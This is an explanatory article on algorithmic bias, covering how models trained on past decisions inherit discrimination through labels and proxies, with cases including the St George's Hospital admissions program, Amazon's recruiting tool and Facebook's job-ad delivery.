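# Bias and social error in machine recommendations: how data-driven systems carried past wrongs into decisions

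## How a system learns from past decisions

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Many of the documented cases involve systems fitted to past records. Since the 1970s, universities, employers, hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices have used such systems to help decide whom to admit, interview, treat, detain or investigate. The records contain the judgements of the people who handled earlier cases, some of whom discriminated or were wrong about a group in some other way. These social errors are recorded in the same way as facts about a person, so a system fitted to the records can repeat them for years.

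Institutions often adopt these systems hoping to remove bias from their decisions. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an influential article on American discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data, in response to the claim that data analysis eliminates human bias. But in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US agency that polices workplace discrimination, Barocas and Selbst (2015) granted that a formal procedure leaves less room for individual prejudice.

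### From records to a recommendation

A firm that wants help choosing whom to interview might start with records of past applicants. Each record holds features, which are facts such as qualifications, years of experience and address, and a label, which is the outcome the system is to predict. Here, the label is whether the applicant was invited to interview. A developer runs a fitting procedure that searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. The result is a model, which turns the features of a new applicant, who has no label yet, into a score.

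The score estimates the unknown probability of the outcome Y for a person with features v. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) writes this probability as P[Y = 1 | V = v]. Someone then chooses a threshold. In the simplest arrangement, which is the standard case in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), the same threshold applies to everybody, and people above it get one recommendation and people below it the other. A recruiter, judge or caseworker receives the recommendation and decides.

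Before a system goes live, developers normally hold back part of the records and check how often the model's output matches the labels on them. Buyers see this rate as the model's accuracy. The held-back records come from the same files as the records used to train the model.

### Four outcomes and three error measures

Comparing a recommendation with its label gives one of four outcomes. Suppose a benefits office screens 100 people for fraud, 20 of whom have committed it.

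| | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the system selected the person, which is bad for them in a fraud check and good for them in a job application. The base rate, the share of people with the outcome, is 20%. Accuracy is 85%, since 15 positive and 70 negative recommendations out of 100 were right.

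The ten people whom the system wrongly flagged can be expressed as a percentage of three different groups. The false positive rate is their share of everyone without the outcome (10 of 80, or 12.5%). The false discovery rate is their share of everyone flagged (10 of 25, or 40%). The false positive share is their share of the whole group (10 of 100, or 10%). An honest claimant will care most about the false positive rate, which is the risk that an honest person is wrongly flagged. An investigator, who knows only who is on the list, will care more about the false discovery rate. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about courts and lenders. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general equalise both rates across them.

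### Two meanings of bias

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the label is true. That assumption can fail in two ways, and the word "bias" is used for both.

Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" to mean a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by a sample that leaves people out or by inaccurate measurements. Social bias, which they call "societal bias", is an objectionable feature of the world itself, and accurate data will record it. Arrest records can have both kinds of bias. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, arrests are an inaccurate measure of crime. Measuring crime perfectly would remove that statistical bias, but the figures would still reflect the social conditions behind crime and a society's choices about what to call a crime.

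*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the practical consequences of this difference with two invented engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and more ratings from the same assessors carry the same prejudice.

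### Where a social error gets in

Bias can enter a system in five main ways: through a label that copies past decisions, a label that is a poor proxy, unrepresentative records, features that act as proxies, and a goal that nobody encoded. A single system can have several of these problems.

The simplest way a system learns bias is by copying past decisions. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges, a model trained on its decisions will give such applicants low scores. Barocas and Selbst write that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". The data does not show whether an applicant was rejected for lack of skill or for being a woman.

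A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), gives the example of a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. In this example, poorer staff live further out, so traffic makes them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the label counts against them even when they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

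Unrepresentative records are hard to correct when an institution's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant offends before trial only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also makes a system's fairness hard to check, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Anyone checking can either measure disparities among accepted people only or fill in the missing outcomes with a second model, whose errors then distort the result. Policing adds a feedback loop, because officers sent to a neighbourhood record more crime there, which then becomes a reason to send more officers.

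Features cause problems when they carry information about a protected attribute, as a postcode does where ethnic groups live apart. Such a feature, called a proxy, may also be useful for prediction. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature because of residential segregation by race, though other companies kept theirs. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute before it becomes worrying, or how relevant the feature must be to justify using it anyway.

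A system can make excellent predictions and still leave out goals that matter to the decision. This is called "omitted payoff bias". For example, a college that ranks applicants by predicted grades ignores the other purposes of higher education. Similarly, a judge may consider that a defendant looks after a child, but a score for the risk of rearrest doesn't include that.

### Two districts

A small example shows how an error in the labels can spread. A panel considers 100 applicants from group A and 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. It invites 60 from group A and 30 from group B. The institution then builds a program from these decisions and, to make the program fair, deletes group membership from the records. The only feature left is the applicant's district. In group A, 20 applicants live in district X and 80 in district Y, while in group B, 80 live in X and 20 in Y.

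The panel paid no attention to districts: within each group it invited the same proportion in both.

- In X it invited 12 of the 20 from group A and 24 of the 80 from group B, which makes 36 of 100.
- In Y it invited 48 of the 80 from group A and 6 of the 20 from group B, which makes 54 of 100.

A model fitted to these records therefore scores every resident of X at 36% and every resident of Y at 54%. These scores are the best estimates of the panel's behaviour that a model can make from district alone, and they do not result from a programming mistake.

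Suppose the program now distributes the same 90 invitations among the same 200 people, starting with the highest scores. The 100 residents of District Y score highest, so all the invitations go to them, and because their scores are equal, the program chooses among them at random. On average, 72 invitations go to group A and 18 to group B. That is four people from A for each one from B, compared with two under the panel, even though the program has no data on group.

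The cut-off causes the widening, not the scores, because it turns a modest difference in scores into an all-or-nothing difference in treatment. The panel's preference was worth 30 percentage points, and group A makes up 80% of Y but only 20% of X, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 18 points, exactly the gap between the districts' scores. Had the program divided the invitations in proportion to the scores, 54 for Y and 36 for X, group A would have received about 50 and group B about 40, a smaller gap than the panel's own.

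In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a general rule for how much label bias a model inherits. They measure a model's bias by rewriting the same application to look male and then female and comparing the scores. If the labels favour men by a fixed average amount, the model inherits that amount multiplied by the degree to which the features reveal gender. This is added to any bias the model would have had with clean labels.

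### Why the accuracy figure looks fine

The developers in the example would test their program against the panel's decisions, the only benchmark they have. On average, the program agrees with the panel on about 117 of the 200 applicants, or 59%. A lottery among all 200 would give each group about 45 invitations, which is what equal qualifications warrant, but it would agree with the panel on only 101 applicants, or just over 50%. A rule that drew all 90 names from group A would agree on 128, or 64%. This test would therefore rank the complete exclusion of group B above both the program and the fair lottery, with the lottery last.

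Breaking the errors down by group may make the audit more misleading. Of the people the program invites, the panel had rejected 40% of those from group A and 70% of those from group B. An auditor who treated the panel's decisions as correct would take these false discovery rates as a sign that the program was too generous to group B.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". Its experiments deliberately corrupt the labels used with software that marks out objects in pictures. On one set of face photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

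Isley and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,112 real applications for a master's degree in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by up to 2.5 points on average. Their models had no gender field, but gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the numerical summaries of essays, letters and CVs that the models used. Neutral pronouns and similar edits weakened this signal but didn't remove it. At the largest distortion, hardly any women remained in the top fifth. The models with the full text summaries fitted the distorted scores better than a model limited to 396 criteria drawn up with admissions staff, but the limited model was more accurate when compared with the original scores. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the distortion was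 artificial and the study covered a single degree course. An ordinary institution could not compare its models with the original scores, because it would have only the distorted ones.

One response is to ignore the label and compare how often each group is invited. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) favours this check because measures tied to recorded labels will pass a model as "fair" when it perfectly reproduces a biased history. In the example, the check reveals the bias (72 against 18) because the groups are assumed to be equally qualified. A real institution would need independent evidence of that, and Isley and colleagues point out that forcing equal rates can penalise a group that is better qualified.

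### Direct and indirect discrimination

The panel and the program would fall into different legal categories. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. If A and B are ethnic groups and the panel preferred A for that reason, it discriminated directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) makes the same distinction for race and ethnic origin. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

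Ranking applicants by district falls under indirect discrimination. Deleting the group column is no defence, because the effect counts and the intention does not, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The ranking could still be defended as justified. That defence ought to fail in this example, since the district has no bearing on anyone's qualifications, but in practice it can look plausible. Barocas and Selbst warned that American law may accept a selection method as a business necessity if it predicts later outcomes at work, and these systems are designed to find such correlations. If the outcomes are ratings by prejudiced supervisors, the evidence for the defence comes from the same biased records the system learned from.

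Someone also has to notice the disadvantage. An applicant from group B whom the program turns down sees only her own refusal. To show that her group is at a disadvantage, she needs the figures for both groups, which the institution may never have collected.

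## 1974 to 1996: the first automated selection and the first finding of discrimination

American lenders were among the first to replace personal judgement with a formula on a large scale. Before the late 1950s, a loan officer read each application and decided from experience. Department stores and finance companies then began giving applicants points for recorded facts and lending to those whose total was high enough. By the end of the 1970s, most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used this method, called credit scoring, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

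Scoring was cheap, since a lender pays little more to score a few million applications than a few hundred, and it promised consistency. Two loan officers with different experience may look at different facts and weigh them differently, and an officer may reject an application at the first weak point without reading on. A formula counts the same facts in the same way every time and lets a strength in one place make up for a weakness in another. The Federal Reserve argued that when two applicants get different results from a formula, the cause lies "entirely" in the information about them. Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, called the result "arguably, more equitable" lending. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, objected that a points system could be objective and still allow creditors to discriminate arbitrarily. Consistency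 ensures that people with the same recorded facts get the same score, but lenders must still decide which facts should count.

### What the 1974 Act asked of a score

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, took effect on 28 October 1975 and at first banned discrimination only by sex and marital status (Koon, 1977, *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act Revisited*). Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. A lender may not use a scoring system that considers race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (Federal Reserve, 2010). A lender may score age, but only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound".

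The eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a continuously updated online version of the rules, attaches four conditions to that phrase:

- The system rests on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to assess creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
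- The lender revalidates it from time to time and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

Even then, the lender may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. According to *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a guide from the trade site BankersOnline, a scoring system that fails the test is still legal, so the definition matters only to lenders that want to use age.

The four conditions test whether a score predicts well. None requires the lender to compare how often it refuses men and women, or black and white applicants. The law relied instead on keeping sex and race out of the formula, a remedy that later proved weak. Credit scoring had one advantage over many later systems because its label did not depend on a loan officer's opinion. The label recorded whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, which lenders could observe only for people they had lent to.

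### Franglen's program

The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London was not based on any such outcome. Its author, Geoffrey Franglen, was the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Assessors rejected three-quarters of the applicants on paper, and about 70% of those they interviewed received an offer, so the first reading mattered most, and it also took a lot of time. In the 1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made these choices and began writing a program to imitate them.

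Like the lenders, Franglen also hoped to make selection more consistent. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law on racial discrimination, later described his method in its investigation report, *Medical School Admissions* (1988). *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the relevant passage. Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match. He took account of every criterion the school considered relevant, not only academic results. To reproduce the selectors' choices, he gave negative weights to being female and to being "non-Caucasian".

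Later accounts often present the case as an early example of machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius, in his study for the Council of Europe, called the old admission files the program's "training data". The commission described a more manual process, in which Franglen chose the weights himself and no fitting procedure searched the files for them. Both methods use past decisions as the standard, and the developer keeps whatever brings the output closer to them. But at St George's a person knowingly entered one penalty for women and another for people he classed as non-Caucasian, whereas a modern fitting procedure can produce such penalties without anyone entering them.

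In 1979 the school had its panel of assessors and the program each grade that year's applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reported a correlation of 90 to 95% between the program's gradings and the panel's. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is a different measure. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

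Neither measure could have exposed the discrimination. The commission estimated that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. If Franglen's program had lacked the two penalties and had interviewed those 60 people in place of 60 others, 120 of its 2,000 decisions would have changed, or 6%. If the 1979 figure does measure agreement, the program already differed from the panel in 5 to 10% of cases, so a difference of that size would not have stood out. And because the panel discriminated too, removing the penalties would probably have made the program agree with the panel less often.

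### The same applicant, scored twice

The national application form did not then ask about race, so the program classed applicants as Caucasian or non-Caucasian by surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, it could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three points from women.

Several people had a chance to object. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school who had worked on discrimination for years, has written that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who worked with the program, told his managers that it discriminated. According to an internal memo, his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". IEEE Spectrum also reports an internal review in which staff noticed the rules about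 names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

The school, however, said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point during reviews (Younge, 1995, *Figure it out*). The 1984 memo makes this hard to accept for the institution as a whole, though many staff may well not have known. Franglen was probably right that the rules came from past admissions, but that was no defence if those admissions were discriminatory.

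Collier had meanwhile noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students. He got one reply, which did not answer his question, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program. In November 1986 he happened to pass an open door while Evans was processing applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would have been rejected.

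The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports. Nothing else in the application had changed, so grades and school reports could not explain the gap. For this applicant at least, the penalties were large enough to reverse the decision. Franglen came into the room during the test. When Collier told him that the program was illegal, he answered, "It used to be worse."

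Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the commission the next day. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Collier recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him. Some told him that he had brought the school into disrepute and had given up any chance of becoming a professor. He became a professor several years later and afterwards received a public apology.

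### The commission's findings

The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. It found that the school had discriminated unlawfully and that the program had "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". Within days the government told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). This was direct discrimination, as defined earlier, because the program gave separate weights to sex and inferred race.

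The consequences for the school were mild. The commission could have served it with a formal notice under the Race Relations Act but chose not to, and Lowry and Macpherson warned that another incident might lead to a prosecution. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered from it and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. By Collier's account the program was in use for four years, so at up to 60 people a year, as many as 240 applicants lost interviews. If 70% of them would have received offers, the same rate as other interviewees, about 170 lost a place. This is an upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would be 17 people, well above the three who were offered places.

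Most of the commission's recommendations were about people. It criticised staff who did not know what the program contained, and those who knew but did not report the bias. It advised that everyone who takes part in a selection is responsible for finding out what the software does. It also recommended that schools train selectors to recognise the risk of discrimination, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage.

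The commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them, but without the question nobody could work out how often each group succeeded. The national admissions bodies began to record applicants' ethnicity in 1990, at the commission's request. American credit files, by contrast, record neither race nor sex, which makes it harder to discriminate openly but also harder to check a lender's decisions. An institution can improve on both approaches by recording the information for checks and keeping it from whoever makes the selection.

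### How a good record hid the bias

Judged by the usual evidence, the makeup of its student body, St George's looked fairer than its neighbours, even though it penalised applicants whose names sounded non-European. About 12% of its students had such names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and it admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools.

A school's share of minority students means little without their share among applicants. A school that attracts many minority applicants can reject a disproportionate number of them and still admit more than a school to which few apply. National figures later showed a similar pattern. Younge reported that black and Asian people made up more than 11% of home applicants to universities in 1994 and more than 9% of those accepted, compared with about 5% of the British population. The gap between applications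 and acceptances does not prove discrimination, since the figures take no account of grades, but a comparison with the population alone would have hidden it.

The rest of the explanation is a second route into the school. After the summer examinations, British universities fill their remaining places through clearing, in which applicants without a place can apply again with their actual grades. Younge reported that 37% of non-Caucasian students at St George's had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Because many minority students got in on their results at this late stage, the final intake did not reflect what had happened in the first round of selection. The figures suggest that early selection, at St George's or elsewhere, had underrated people who went on to get the grades. They do not show how many the program itself had turned away, because some of these students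 may have come to clearing after refusals from other schools.

The comparison with other schools may also reflect discrimination at those schools, which is why Lowry and Macpherson found the 12% "more worrying than reassuring". McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, point out that differences in intake between schools cannot show discrimination, because they do not compare equally qualified applicants. The researchers found that, among people who applied to medical schools in 1981, those with non-European surnames were less likely to get a place even after allowing for qualifications. In a national study of 6,901 people who applied in 1990, they found a 1.46-fold disadvantage for ethnic minorities. Selectors at other schools evidently treated applicants unequally without using Franglen's program.

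The bias at St George's was easier to detect because it was written into the program. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that an algorithm can expose hidden human discrimination, and Collier's test is an example. He could submit the same application twice, changing only sex and race, and get an answer within minutes. A human selector would have recognised the form the second time. Yet the program had run for four years before Collier tried this. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff regarded the program as unquestionable. It also penalised every applicant who met the criteria, whereas a fair-minded assessor on the old panel might have ignored the penalties.

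### Three sources of bias in a computer system

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave researchers a vocabulary for such cases in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. A random fault is not bias in this sense, and neither is a systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome. The penalties at St George's meet the definition because they were both systematic and unfair.

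Friedman and Nissenbaum then sort biases by source. Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or individuals and exists before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn human matters into something a computer can process. In one of their examples, an airline booking system has room for only a few flights on its first screen, so airlines that the ranking regularly puts on later screens lose customers. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, when the users, the population or society's knowledge and values have changed since it was designed.

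The main bias at St George's was preexisting. Lowry and Macpherson wrote in 1988 that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system.

The program determined race from surname and birthplace, which are a crude guide to anyone's ethnicity. It could penalise a white applicant with a foreign name and overlook a black applicant who was born in London and had an English name. A more accurate rule would have made the discrimination more thorough, so fixing a technical fault does not improve a system when its purpose is wrong.

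The case for emergent bias is weaker, because the penalty for women was unfair from the first day, before any change in the applicants. A program built on the choices of the 1970s would still have looked more outdated each year, since by 1988 women made up nearly half of all new medical students. The closest thing to an emergent problem was a change in the users. Franglen knew his rules, but by 1982 the school relied on them for every application, and many of the staff involved had never seen them.

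The classification also helps to show the limits of the school's main remedy. Scrapping the program removed the crude rule about names but not the preexisting bias, which came from the selectors whose judgements Franglen had copied. In 1995 the National Union of Students still believed that selection procedures discriminated. Younge did not find this surprising, since the program had gone into service only after it closely matched the traditional procedure.

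## 2008 to 2019: leaving out race and sex, and why it was not enough

The obvious way to fix a program that contains a penalty for women is to remove sex as an input, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". American credit law had required lenders to do this since the 1970s, and doing so at St George's would have closed the gap that Collier found. It works well when the program's author wrote the penalties in by hand. But a fitted model's weights come from past records, and the model can reproduce much of a penalty from the features that remain.

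### How other features replace the missing one

Suppose recruiters at a firm used to mark every woman ten points below an equally good man, and half the applicants were women. The firm deletes sex from its records and fits a model to the marks. One remaining feature is whether a CV mentions netball, which is true for 40% of the women and 10% of the men. Women therefore make up 80% of the applicants who mention it and 40% of those who don't, so the average mark is eight points too low in the first group and four points too low in the second. The model reproduces this difference by deducting four points from anyone who mentions netball, including men, although no recruiter cared about the game.

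With this one feature, women score on average 1.2 points below equally good men, about an eighth of the old penalty. Adding more features restores more of the penalty. Suppose 45% of the women and 15% of the men have worked part-time, 20% of the women and 10% of the men have a language degree, and the three features are unrelated within each sex. Netball multiplies the odds that an applicant is a woman by four, part-time work by three and a language degree by two. Together they make the odds 24 to 1, a probability of 96%, so a model that can use the combination deducts 9.6 of the original ten points from anyone with all three. The average gap between women and men rises to 2.2 points. A real CV contains far more such features, and the closer they come to identifying every woman, the closer the gap gets to the original ten points.

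The fitting procedure gives netball a weight because this improves the match with the old marks. It does this without working out anyone's sex. Deleting netball as well would help only a little if other features carried the same information.

An employer could also discriminate this way on purpose, which lawyers call masking. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a firm that finds that 90% of people with a certain model of car and a certain postal code who were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The firm could reject everyone in that group and say it had never looked at skin colour.

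### The first methods for finding proxies

Three computer scientists in Pisa, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), started a field of research with *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*. They studied rules that software extracts from records, such as "if the applicant lives in this city, refuse the loan". A rule's confidence is the share of matching applicants for whom it holds. To test for discrimination, they added a protected attribute to a rule and measured how much its confidence rose:

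extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

Here C is the refusal, B is ordinary facts such as the applicant's city, and A is membership of a protected group. If a bank refuses 25% of all applicants from a city and 75% of black applicants from that city, the extended lift is 3. A rule counts as discriminatory once its extended lift reaches a chosen limit, called α.

That test requires a record of each applicant's race. The paper's main result covers the case in which the bank has deleted that record, and it formalizes redlining, an old American practice in which lenders avoided whole neighbourhoods where black people lived. Suppose the bank refuses 90% of applicants from one neighbourhood, and outside information shows that 80% of the applicants there are black. Even if every accepted applicant is black, 70% of the applicants are both black and refused, so the bank refuses at least 70 of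 every 80 black applicants there, or 87.5%. An auditor can therefore establish, without knowing any applicant's race, that this refusal rate is at least 3.5 times the rate for the city.

The calculation gives only a minimum, and it soon becomes useless in mixed areas. If half the applicants are black and the bank refuses half of all applicants, the minimum is zero. The calculation also cannot show motive, since the bank may refuse white applicants from the same neighbourhood just as often.

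Deleting the proxies along with the protected attribute can make predictions worse, because some proxies, like the distance to work, are also useful for prediction. In a 2016 article in the *California Law Review*, Barocas and Selbst described the dilemma this creates for an employer, which may have little left to judge by if it removes all the proxies but preserves the disadvantage if it keeps them. The dilemma is real when the labels are sound but can be illusory when they are prejudiced, because netball also predicts the recruiters' marks and has nothing to do with the work.

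### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon ran into the problem with recruiting software it had never announced. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation, drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built programs to search the web for promising candidates and to rate applicants from one to five stars. It made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men.

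By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models were not rating applicants for software developer and other technical jobs neutrally between the sexes. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman presumed that few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended the two women's colleges.

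A majority of men in the records does not by itself lead a model to penalize the word "women's". If Amazon had hired the same proportion of its female and male applicants, the word would not have helped a model predict who was hired. Either recruiters had chosen a smaller proportion of the women who applied, or the models rewarded resemblance to earlier candidates, most of whom were men. Dastin does not specify what the models were trained to predict, so both explanations are possible.

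Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models could still have found other discriminatory ways to sort people, since others of their 50,000 terms could hint at an applicant's sex, as netball does. Executives lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias was only part of the reason, because the models also often recommended unqualified people, and the results looked almost random. Even a tool this poor at finding good engineers can consistently score women lower.

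It is unknown whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Nobody has published the size of the penalty. The story became the standard example of bias in hiring software, but it is based on anonymous accounts of a system that no outsider has tested.

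### Neutral targeting, skewed audiences

Researchers have much better measurements of Facebook's advertising system, which operates earlier in hiring, when people find out that a job exists. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica placed housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to remove age, sex and postcode from the options advertisers could use to target housing, job and credit advertisements.

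Facebook still decided which of the eligible users would see each advertisement. It runs an auction for each free space on a user's screen, and the advertisement with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's estimates of how well the advertisement performs and how much it will interest the user. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on advertisements to find out how this step affects who sees them when the advertiser excludes nobody by sex or race.

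Researchers found that changing only an advertisement's budget changed who saw it. They ran the same advertisement on daily budgets from $1 to $50, and men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a low-budget advertisement loses more of the auctions to reach them. This can happen even if no model is given or infers anyone's sex.

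The picture mattered much more. Without pictures or text, a link to a bodybuilding site reached an audience that was 48% male, and a link to a cosmetics site reached one that was 40% male. With pictures, the figures were 91% for bodybuilding and 5% for cosmetics. To test whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made a set of pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all American users, invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. Users' reactions could not explain this difference because they could not see the pictures. Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the pictures and predicted whom they would interest.

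The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. All the advertisements ran at the same time, with the same budget and the same target audience of 1.8 million North Carolina voters. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% black for taxi driver jobs. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because all the advertisements faced it equally.

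The figures for race are less reliable than those for sex. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people they reach but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from region, by targeting white voters in one set of regions and black voters in another. In the job tests, a regional difference in interest could therefore look like a racial one. For housing, they removed this problem by running every advertisement twice with the regions swapped. The audiences still ranged from 51% to over 72% black. Ali and colleagues do not make claims about lumber advertisements in general or call every skew unlawful.

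Their results show that limits on targeting cannot prevent skewed delivery. Such limits may even increase it, because a broader target audience gives the platform more people to choose from. The transparent pictures affected delivery more when the ads targeted the whole American audience than when they targeted smaller lists of users.

### The rulings on Meta's job advertisements

Complaints about ad delivery followed. In 2022 an American group of women truckers told the federal employment regulator that some job advertisements on Facebook had reached audiences more than 99% male, according to Air Freight News' *Facebook job ads illegally discriminate, female truckers*. In Europe the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements in several countries and let Facebook choose the audience. Women made up 97% of those who saw the receptionist advertisements, and men made up 96%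 of those who saw the mechanic advertisements, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Test results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*). The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. The ruling does not bind Meta, but a court would have to consider it in any later case, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination, on 10 October 2025, and Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, *Meta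 rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

These cases involve more than proxies, because Meta could still use gender itself in its predictions after removing it from advertisers' menus. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch foundation behind the complaint, told Anadolu Ajansı in an October 2026 interview (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that Meta had admitted at the hearing that ad delivery uses gender along with age, interests and location. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports, more cautiously, that Meta acknowledged that gender data "can be part of the algorithm".

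### A child-welfare score without indigenous status

A government system in Latin America provides a more direct test, because its developers deliberately left the attribute out of the model itself. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of the system in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. Their organisation, Eticas, completed the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The model scores 3.9 million children each month, using 280 variables from sources such as school, census and criminal records. Local childhood offices receive alerts for children at or above the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

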